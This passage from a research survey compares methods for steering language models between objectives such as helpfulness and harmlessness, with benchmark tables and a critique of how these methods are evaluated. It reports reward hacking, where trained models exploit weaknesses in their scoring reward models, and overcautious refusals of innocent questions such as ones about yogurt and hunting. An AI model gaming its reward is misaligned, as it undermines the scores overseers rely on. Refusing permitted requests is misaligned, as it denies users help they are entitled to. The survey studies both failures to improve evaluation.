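The most complete set of scores comes from Lee and colleagues, who reported four measures for five methods in October 2026. All five methods use Llama-2 7B. Each value is an average over five training seeds, and the figure after ± is the standard deviation between seeds. The first two pairs of objectives use BeaverTails and the third uses Reddit TL;DR.

| Method | Hypervolume | Average weighted reward | Worst weighted reward | Gap |
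|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmlessness, helpfulness** | | | | |
| Rewarded Soups | 8.79 ± 0.08 | 0.98 | 0.29 | 2.03 |
| Bone Soups | 9.48 ± 0.11 | 1.12 | 0.41 | 2.00 |
| RiC | 6.60 ± 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.02 | 2.16 |
| Panacea | 7.72 ± 0.32 | 0.77 | 0.32 | 1.25 |
| MAESTRO | 10.59 ± 0.22 | 1.32 | 0.76 | 1.16 |
| **Humor, helpfulness** | | | | |
| Rewarded Soups | 5.54 ± 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 2.00 |
| Bone Soups | 6.98 ± 0.37 | 1.23 | 0.67 | 1.82 |
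| RiC | 4.55 ± 0.49 | 0.90 | −0.05 | 2.31 |
| Panacea | 4.46 ± 0.09 | 0.77 | 0.20 | 1.35 |
| MAESTRO | 8.87 ± 0.28 | 1.51 | 1.08 | 1.11 |
| **Summary quality, faithfulness** | | | | |
| Rewarded Soups | 0.92 ± 0.02 | 0.33 | −0.27 | 1.96 |
| Bone Soups | 1.47 ± 0.03 | 0.65 | −0.18 | 2.26 |
| RiC | 1.32 ± 0.04 | 0.33 | −0.24 | 1.32 |
| Panacea | 0.79 ± 0.02 | 0.67 | −0.62 | 3.14 |
| MAESTRO | 1.48 ± 0.11 | 0.60 | −0.28 | 2.15 |

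On dialogue, MAESTRO leads on every measure, and by much more than the variation between seeds except on the gap for harmlessness and helpfulness, where Panacea is close behind. The lead in average weighted reward matters most here, because that lead does not depend on a reference point or on where the rewards' zeros are set.

On summaries, MAESTRO and Bone Soups tie on hypervolume, since the difference of 0.01 is far smaller than MAESTRO's variation between seeds. MAESTRO ranks third on average weighted reward, behind Panacea and Bone Soups, and third on the gap. It ranks only fourth on the worst weighted reward, the measure closest to its training objective.

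Panacea has the lowest hypervolume on summaries but the highest average weighted reward. Its best-served preference gets 2.52 (its worst result plus the gap between worst and best), compared with 1.87 for MAESTRO. Its average is therefore high partly because its results are very good for some preferences, even though they are very poor for others.

Two of the baselines differ slightly from the published methods. Lee and colleagues had to write their own version of Panacea, and they left out the final extrapolation step of Bone Soups because the released code tunes it on data that overlap with the training set. The tables also omit multi-objective RLHF, which would have shown how much of the attainable front each method covers.

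### When there is little front to trace

Lee and colleagues attribute the mixed results on summaries to the objectives, which hardly conflict. The rank correlation between the two summary rewards is −0.19, compared with −0.66 for harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails and −0.43 for humor and helpfulness.

If two qualities are independent, a model can usually have both. Suppose half of the starting model's summaries are faithful and half are well written, independently, so a quarter are both. Each quality earns a reward of 1 when present and 0 when absent, and the KL coefficient is 0.1. At equal weights, the ideal RLHF solution makes 99.3% of summaries faithful and 99.3% well written. Any weight between 0.3 and 0.7 keeps both shares above 95%, and most settings land near the corner of the Pareto front where both shares are high. Compared with equal weights, putting all the weight on faithfulness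 raises it by less than one percentage point and returns good writing to 50%, so the extreme settings are barely worth choosing.

If no summary could have both qualities, the same calculation would give a front running from almost entirely faithful summaries to almost entirely well-written ones. A stronger KL penalty creates a trade-off even between independent qualities, because improving either one adds to the drift that the penalty limits. It also shortens the front. With a coefficient of 1, equal weights make 62% of summaries faithful and 62% well written, and putting all the weight on one quality raises its share only to 73%.

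A short front is therefore evidence of poor steerability only if a longer one was possible. The best way to check is to train a few separate models with RLHF, one per preference, and see how far their scores spread. Many of MAESTRO's settings on summaries were dominated, as the example predicts for lopsided weights.

### Scoring with the reward models used in training

In most of these studies, the same reward models supplied the training signal and score the sweep. A high score can therefore mean that the responses are good or that the model has learned to produce responses those reward models overrate.

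The scorers are also small. The usual models for harmlessness and helpfulness are versions of GPT-2 Large with about 0.8 billion parameters, roughly a ninth the size of the 7-billion-parameter models they score. The humor classifier is a version of DistilBERT with about 66 million parameters. *Bone Soups* reports accuracies of 74% for harmlessness and 73% for helpfulness on held-out human comparisons. Human labels are noisy, so no model could get close to 100%. But these accuracies are for ordinary responses, and training against a reward model pushes the language model toward unusual responses that the reward model scores wrongly.

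*MATO* reports a case of this in the trade-off between helpfulness and humor. Multi-objective RLHF and RiC both produced smooth, well-spread fronts, but they were also more likely to exploit weaknesses in the reward models without giving meaningful responses. Methods that only changed the prompt had uneven fronts. A smooth front therefore partly reflects how closely a model has fitted the reward models used to score it.

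The overlap between training and scoring can be less obvious. Erdogan trained without a reward model, but DPA's reward model, which scored the responses, was trained on the same collections of ratings. Erdogan also measured how often the model gave the preferred response in a held-out pair a higher probability than the rejected one. This needs no scorer, so it avoids the reward model's errors, but it doesn't test whether the model writes good responses. DPA's lead over DPO on AlpacaEval disappeared under a different judge, which suggests how much a change of scorer can matter.

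### Re-scoring with unseen reward models

Lee and colleagues tested this directly for harmlessness against helpfulness. They rescored every method's existing responses with reward models that no method had trained on, one per objective. MAESTRO still had the outermost front on both BeaverTails and HH-RLHF. RiC's front was well inside the fronts of the reinforcement learning methods.

They attribute RiC's fall to its dependence on the reward models that labelled its training data. This is plausible, but reinforcement learning also optimises against those models, arguably more strongly. RiC may also have fallen because its prompts specify scores far above almost any in its training data, and it has no KL penalty to keep its responses close to ordinary text. RiC was already the weakest method on this pair before the change of scorer, though by a smaller margin.

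The test makes it unlikely that MAESTRO's lead comes only from fitting its own scorers. However, it covers only one pair of objectives, and it does not rule out errors shared by the old and new scorers. Shared errors are likely if both sets of scorers were trained on similar comparisons.

On HH-RLHF, the new scorers also revealed a fault in every method. With most of the weight on harmlessness, the models refuse innocent questions such as the one about yogurt, because the original harmlessness model rewards these refusals. The new harmlessness model gives them a negative score. Under the new scorers, in the half of each front that favours harmlessness, putting more weight on harmlessness therefore lowers the scores on both objectives.

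Lee and colleagues consider BeaverTails the cleaner comparison because refusal is usually the right response to its questions. That is reasonable for ranking the methods, but HH-RLHF is more informative for judging whether the control works, because it is hard to detect that a model refuses too much when most of the test questions are harmful.

### What an average leaves out

A point on the front is an average over thousands of prompts. Suppose one model scores 1.0 for harmlessness on every response, and another scores 1.5 on 90% of them and −3.5 on the rest. Both average 1.0, so they occupy the same place on the plot, even though one in ten of the second model's responses is seriously harmful.

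Averages can also hide failures of control. If average helpfulness rises by 0.2 when its weight goes from 0.5 to 0.6, every response may have become slightly more helpful, or a tenth of them may have improved by 2 points while the others stayed the same. A sweep uses the same prompts at every vector, so researchers already have the data to distinguish these cases. They could report the share of prompts on which a higher weight produced a higher score, and the share of responses that scored below some minimum.

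### What a sound evaluation would report

A useful report would plot every point with its weights, including dominated points, and show the variation between training seeds. It would give the hypervolume with its reference point and grid, the share of that hypervolume that comes from the best single point, and an order score based on the individual objectives. In the worked example, (0.6, 0.6) alone covers 0.36 of the 0.45, so the other two settings add a fifth of the total.

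The same sweep can test more directly whether users can trust the control. For each preference vector, researchers can calculate the weighted reward at every point on the grid and check whether a user with those preferences would have done better by stating different weights. This would never happen with a perfectly trained model, but it happened at five of the eleven settings with RiC on summaries.

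The comparison needs at least two baselines. The starting model, given the same prompts, shows how much control existed before training, and separate RLHF runs show how much control training could achieve. The scores should come from reward models not used in training, or from judges who know which trade-off the user requested.

Finally, a sweep should measure qualities that are not in the preference vector, such as length and factual accuracy. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) studied how well prompts steer ordinary language models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.3-70B, on qualities such as reading difficulty and formality. It distinguishes miscalibration, where the requested quality changes too much or too little, from side effects, where other qualities change too. Side effects were severe in every model, and more detailed prompts helped only slightly. A plot of helpfulness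 against harmlessness can't show side effects on any other quality.

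## What users can specify in practice

In a sweep, researchers choose the weights and look at the scores. A user instead starts with a kind of response in mind and has to express it as numbers for objectives that someone else chose.

### An objective means what its scorer rewards

The developer fixes the objectives by choosing the reward models, and the names in the prompt can mislead users about what those models reward. In Gupta and colleagues' experiments on summaries, the entailment reward is higher for concise summaries and the quality reward is higher for comprehensive ones. A user who raises the entailment weight to get fewer errors will probably get less detail too.

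"Harmless" is especially hard to interpret. Lee and colleagues' prompt explains it as avoiding "harmful, unsafe, or unethical content", which most people would not take to include lawful hunting. But the scorer rewards refusals, so their model declined the question about animals to hunt when all the weight was on harmlessness. With equal weights, its response included a reminder about licences and local laws, which is probably what a cautious person would want. Someone new to the model could not guess that equal weights would produce this response.

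A weight also can't change how the scorer measures harm. A nurse who asks about overdose thresholds and a parent who sets up an assistant for a child could both choose a weight of 0.5 and mean different things by it.

The same weights can also produce different behaviour in different models. In Gupta and colleagues' fake-identity example, with a helpfulness weight of 0.8, the MO-ODPO model advised against the plan, while the RiC model proposed a new résumé with a fake name and address and warned that getting caught could mean a lot of trouble. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that weights can guide the outcome but not guarantee it.

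The released DPA model has only two objectives, so its users can't use the weights to ask for humor or a lower reading level. The helpfulness weights that RLHFlow suggests, whole numbers from 71 to 100, are unevenly spaced across the trained range, as the table shows.

| Helpfulness weight | Verbosity weight | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0° |
| 99 | −14 | −8° |
| 98 | −20 | −11° |
| 90 | −44 | −26° |
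| 80 | −60 | −37° |
| 72 | −69 | −44° |
| 71 | −70 | −45° |

Lowering the helpfulness weight from 100 to 99 covers almost a fifth of the trained range, while lowering it from 72 to 71 covers less than a fiftieth. RLHFlow recommends choosing the ratio between the two weights first, which avoids these uneven steps.

### Do models read the numbers?

Trained models clearly respond to the numbers in their prompts, though it is less certain how precisely. RiC's scores rose with the requested scores, and MOC's results stayed in the right order for weights it had not trained on.

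Cheng and colleagues argue that to use a target score well, a RiC model has to judge which of its training examples had scores close to the target, and that language models lack this skill. They cite research suggesting that language models represent numbers digit by digit. If so, a model could represent 1.9 and 2.0 quite differently, although they are almost the same request. This worry is reasonable, but Cheng and colleagues don't directly test whether RiC has this problem.

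Models without this kind of training handle numerical requests badly. *GenCtrl* (2026) reports an experiment that asked Qwen models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters for text at a given level of formality, from 0 to 1. Calibration stopped improving at about 4 billion parameters, and even the largest model missed the requested level by about 0.25 on average. If the requests covered the scale evenly, a model that ignored them and always wrote at 0.5 would do equally well. In another test, three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters had five attempts at each request and still overshot badly, although each new prompt stated the requested level and the level of the previous attempt.

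These models had never seen the formality scorer's scale, so they had to guess what "formality 0.3" meant, as a human writer would. RiC trains models on thousands of scored examples, so this result shows why such training is necessary, not that it fails.

### Labels instead of numbers

UC-MOA, an alternative from Cheng and colleagues, puts a label in the prompt instead of target scores. Each label stands for a utility function, a rule that turns a response's scores into a single value. Unlike a weighted reward, a utility function can be non-linear. For example, it could rise with helpfulness but drop sharply when brevity falls below 3. That function ranks answer E first in the mortgage example, which no choice of weights can do.

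The method first trains ten small networks, one per utility function. Their design ensures that a higher score on any objective always raises the value, and the training loss pushes the functions apart so that they represent different tastes. The language model then learns from labeled responses:

1. The reward models score a response, and each of the ten functions turns the scores into a value.
2. Each value becomes a percentile, the share of responses in the dataset that have a lower value under the same function.
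3. The function with the highest percentile supplies the label, and the language model learns to write the response when the prompt contains that label.

A label records which taste a response suits best, but the response may still not be good. In the paper's example, the winning percentile is only 67.67. As in RiC, later rounds sample new responses and train on the better ones.

On Llama-2 7B, UC-MOA took 11.3 GPU hours for the assistant task, compared with 20.3 for RiC, and Cheng and colleagues report that it produced better fronts. Their ablations suggest that avoiding numbers only partly explains the improvement. When they kept the labels but used linear utility functions, which express the same preferences as weights, the fronts were still good but worse than with the non-linear functions.

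Labels also limit users' choices. Ten labels give users only ten settings, and they can't ask for something in between because label 5 need not lie between labels 4 and 6. Using fifteen functions instead of ten made little difference to the fronts, but a good front doesn't guarantee that each user will find a suitable point on it.

To check that the model follows its labels, Cheng and colleagues requested the ninth function on the trade-off between harmlessness and humor. The responses had an average normalised value of 0.68 under that function and between 0.49 and 0.58 under the other nine. This is weak evidence, because they report the result for only one label. If the ninth function also averages 0.68 when the prompt contains a different label, the label has no effect. A full test would use each label in turn and compare the responses' average values under all ten functions.

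### Twelve raters and five prompts

Cheng and colleagues also asked people to compare UC-MOA with RiC. They wrote five prompts that called for both humor and something useful, such as interview tips that also lighten the mood. For each prompt, twelve volunteers chose between one response from each system, shown in random order without the systems' names. UC-MOA won 46 of the 60 votes (77%; binomial test, p < 0.001).

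That test treats the votes as 60 independent observations, but they are twelve opinions on each of five pairs of responses. One poor response from RiC could lose twelve votes at once. If each prompt counts as one observation, even winning all five would give p = 0.06.

It is also unclear what the raters were judging. According to the main text, they chose the response that better satisfied both objectives. The printed instructions first describe the study as being about which responses people find more humorous, then direct raters to choose the response they prefer.

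The study gives some evidence that people liked UC-MOA's responses at one trade-off. It can't show whether labels give users better control than numbers do, mainly because the raters never changed a setting and the prompts already asked for humor in words.

### Asking for an objective outside training

A prompt-conditioned model accepts any text, so a user can name an objective that was not part of its training. Lee and colleagues' transfer experiment suggests that this sometimes works. On a new pair of objectives, their models covered four to five times the range of the prompted starting model, and the result held for both BeaverTails and HH-RLHF. The ratio is large partly because the starting model barely responded to the prompts.

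At least some of the transfer may come from response length rather than a general ability to act on stated preferences. A model trained to trade off harmlessness against helpfulness learns to write long, detailed answers when the helpfulness weight is high and often short ones when it is low, because refusals are short. The humor classifier gives higher scores to brief, casual replies. Replacing "harmless" with "humor" in the prompt could therefore raise the humor score even if the model has learned nothing about jokes.

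A better test would use an objective unrelated to length, or a made-up word in place of "humor". Until someone runs one, it seems safest to treat an untrained objective as an ordinary instruction with a number attached. The user will get no warning if the model can't weigh that objective.

### How can people find their weights?

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Orchestrator*, argue that users often struggle to choose weights. Their example is a question about a sensitive political topic, where the user would have to decide how much weight to give honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness. They don't test this claim on users, but it is plausible because a weight's effect depends on the scale of the reward, which the user never sees.

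With two objectives, a user can try all eleven preference vectors in steps of 0.1 and keep the best. Four objectives give 286 vectors at the same step size, which is too many to try, so the user needs another way to express a preference.

UC-MOA lets users score a few responses, then picks the utility function whose values are closest to those scores by mean squared error. This confuses how strictly users score with what they prefer. Suppose a strict user rates two responses 0.2 and 0.4. One function values them at 0.6 and 0.8, which matches the user's ranking and the gap between the scores. Another values both at 0.3. The mean squared errors are 0.16 and 0.01, so the system picks the second function, which gives both responses the same value. Cheng and colleagues report no test of this option.

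**Choosing between responses.** Asking users to compare responses avoids the problem of strictness. *Few-shot Steerable Alignment* tests comparisons with simulated users who always choose either the more helpful or the more honest of two UltraFeedback responses. On pairs where the two qualities conflict, a reward model that doesn't distinguish between users is right half the time. A model conditioned on ten of a user's choices is almost as accurate as one trained only for that type of user. A fine-tuned Gemma-2B shows similar gains, measured by which response it favours rather than by the text it generates.

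Only conflicting pairs reveal which type of user is choosing. If the two scores follow a normal distribution with a correlation of $\rho$, the share of pairs that conflict is

$$c = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}.$$

A user's choice between a conflicting pair shows which of the two preferences they hold, while any other choice leaves both equally likely, so the best possible guess after one choice is wrong with probability $(1-c)/2$. After $n$ independent choices by a user who makes no mistakes, this probability falls to $(1-c)^n/2$.

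| Correlation | Pairs that conflict | Error after one choice | Error after five |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.65 | 73% | 14% | 0.1% |
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 1.6% |
| 0.7 | 25% | 37% | 12% |

Comparisons are therefore efficient when objectives conflict strongly, as helpfulness and harmlessness do in Lee and colleagues' data. When objectives are positively correlated, most comparisons are wasted, but the user also gains less from finding the right setting. Real users would need more choices than the table suggests, partly because many have preferences between the two extremes.

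**Predicting weights from the question.** Liu and colleagues remove the user's choice altogether, at least by default. They take the preferred response to each question in a dataset and score it with every reward model. A softmax then turns the scores $r_1, \dots, r_k$ into weights:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{r_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\tau}},$$

where $\tau$ controls how uneven the weights are. A small network learns to predict these weights from the question alone.

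The formula makes the doubtful assumption that a quality is important if the preferred response scores highly on it. Almost any answer to a question about bread is harmless, so harmlessness may get a large weight even though it barely distinguishes one answer from another. The weights also depend on the arbitrary zero points of the reward models. With $\tau = 1$, scores of (1, 0) give weights of about (0.73, 0.27), and adding 2 to every score on the second objective swaps them. In the *Meta-Aligner* experiments, weights calculated directly from reward scores also performed worse than random ones.

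Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on UltraFeedback with four objectives, once with equal weights for every question and once with weights predicted for each question. With GPT-4o as the judge, predicted weights raised the win rate from 41.4% to 47.3% on AlpacaEval 2 and from 44.2% to 63.5% on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts. This is fairly good evidence that one fixed trade-off doesn't suit every question. Their theorem adds little, because as printed it gives only lower bounds on how far each approach falls short of the optimum, and the shortfall may not shrink to zero even if its lower bound does.

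The predicted weights depend on the question, not the user, so a student and a banker who ask the same question about mortgages get the same weights. Because these weights come from responses that the dataset's raters preferred, they reflect an average user, which preference vectors were meant to avoid. Predicted weights make more sense as a starting point that each user can adjust, and Liu and colleagues propose them as defaults for people who state no preference.

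### Plain instructions to stronger models

A user of a capable assistant can describe the response they want in ordinary language, which can express limits and conditions that a preference vector can't, such as "under 100 words unless the question is about medicine". But the model then has to work out from the description how much to change and what to leave alone.

*A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* measures both problems on a rewriting task. It scores texts on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length, each calculated by a fixed formula and scaled to 0–1. Each of the 64 texts has 32 goals, and each goal changes three of these qualities and keeps the fourth the same. The prompts use "slightly" for changes below 0.2, "much" for changes above 0.5 and no modifier for changes in between.

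Suppose a text has a reading difficulty of 0.2 and formality of 0.5, and the user wants a difficulty of 0.6 with the same formality. The model produces a text with difficulty 0.5 and formality 0.8. The steering error is the distance from the goal, $\sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.3^2} \approx 0.32$. Miscalibration is the error along the requested direction divided by the requested change, $0.1/0.4 = 0.25$. The side-effect measure is the unrequested movement divided by the total movement, $0.3/\sqrt{0.3^2+0.3^2} \approx 0.71$.

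That example is close to how the best models behaved. Llama-3.3-70B had the lowest median for side effects, at 0.718. Median steering error was 0.452 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.429 for GPT-4.1, compared with 0.770 for random outputs. Larger models were more accurate in the size of a change, and miscalibration fell from 0.667 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama to 0.455 for a 70-billion-parameter one, but side effects hardly improved.

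When asked for text that was harder to read, Llama-3.3-70B made it more formal as a side effect. Its steering error was 0.404 when the user wanted difficulty and formality to move in the same direction and 0.535 when the user wanted them to move in opposite directions. Steering was therefore less accurate for users with unusual combinations of preferences, as it is when rewards are correlated.

The models were capable of better responses. When Llama-3.1-8B wrote four versions and a program kept the one closest to the goals, it matched the goals more closely than GPT-4.1 did. Further gains took a lot of compute, since each doubling of the number of versions lowered the median error by at most 0.031.

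Using reinforcement learning to reduce Llama-3.1-8B's steering error on reading difficulty and formality cut the average error from 0.300 to 0.119, compared with 0.210 for the best of 128 versions from the untrained model. The method is similar to training with target scores, except that the prompt states the target in words. Side effects did not improve, averaging 0.147 before training and 0.160 afterwards. The starting value was low partly because the untrained model copied 13% of the texts unchanged, and a copy has no side effects.

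The paper also reports that training nearly removed the difference in side effects between requests to move both qualities the same way and requests to move them in opposite directions. But this was mainly because side effects got worse for the easier requests, from 0.216 to 0.322, while they improved only from 0.330 to 0.317 for the harder ones.

Words of degree are also a coarse control. In *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, Tabach (2026) gave Claude Haiku instructions to change a resource allocation, using ten words from "slightly" to "drastically". Over 6,620 runs, the ten words produced only five different median outputs, and the four mildest words all produced the same one. As the simulated system approached its capacity, the choice of word stopped mattering. The study tested one small model on a task unrelated to writing, but it suggests that a user who replaces "slightly" with "somewhat"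 may see no change.

More detailed requests don't necessarily give users more control. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) found that control got worse as the requested behaviour became more specific. Its tests cover requests for one behaviour at a time, in areas such as language and personality.

None of these experiments compares a conditioned model with a strong assistant given the same request in plain words, which is the choice a developer faces. The strongest models in the rewriting study date from 2025, so current assistants may make smaller errors. Conditioned models may be better for small, repeatable adjustments, because training can give each number a consistent effect. Plain language is better for anything the developer did not anticipate.

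### Controls in commercial assistants

Commercial assistants have tended to offer a few named settings. Anthropic added writing styles such as concise and formal to its Claude app in November 2024. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it gave developers a verbosity parameter with three values (low, medium and high) and introduced preset personalities in ChatGPT. None of these controls takes a vector of reward weights. A verbosity level is closer to a target than to a weight, because it describes how long the response should be, not how much helpfulness the user would give up to get that length.

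Users can't tell from these settings how the developers trained the models. A "low verbosity" setting could add a hidden instruction to the prompt, or it could correspond to a label on training examples, as in SteerLM, or to a weight on a length reward used in reinforcement learning. All three could make responses shorter, so a verbosity control is not evidence that a company uses any of the methods described here.
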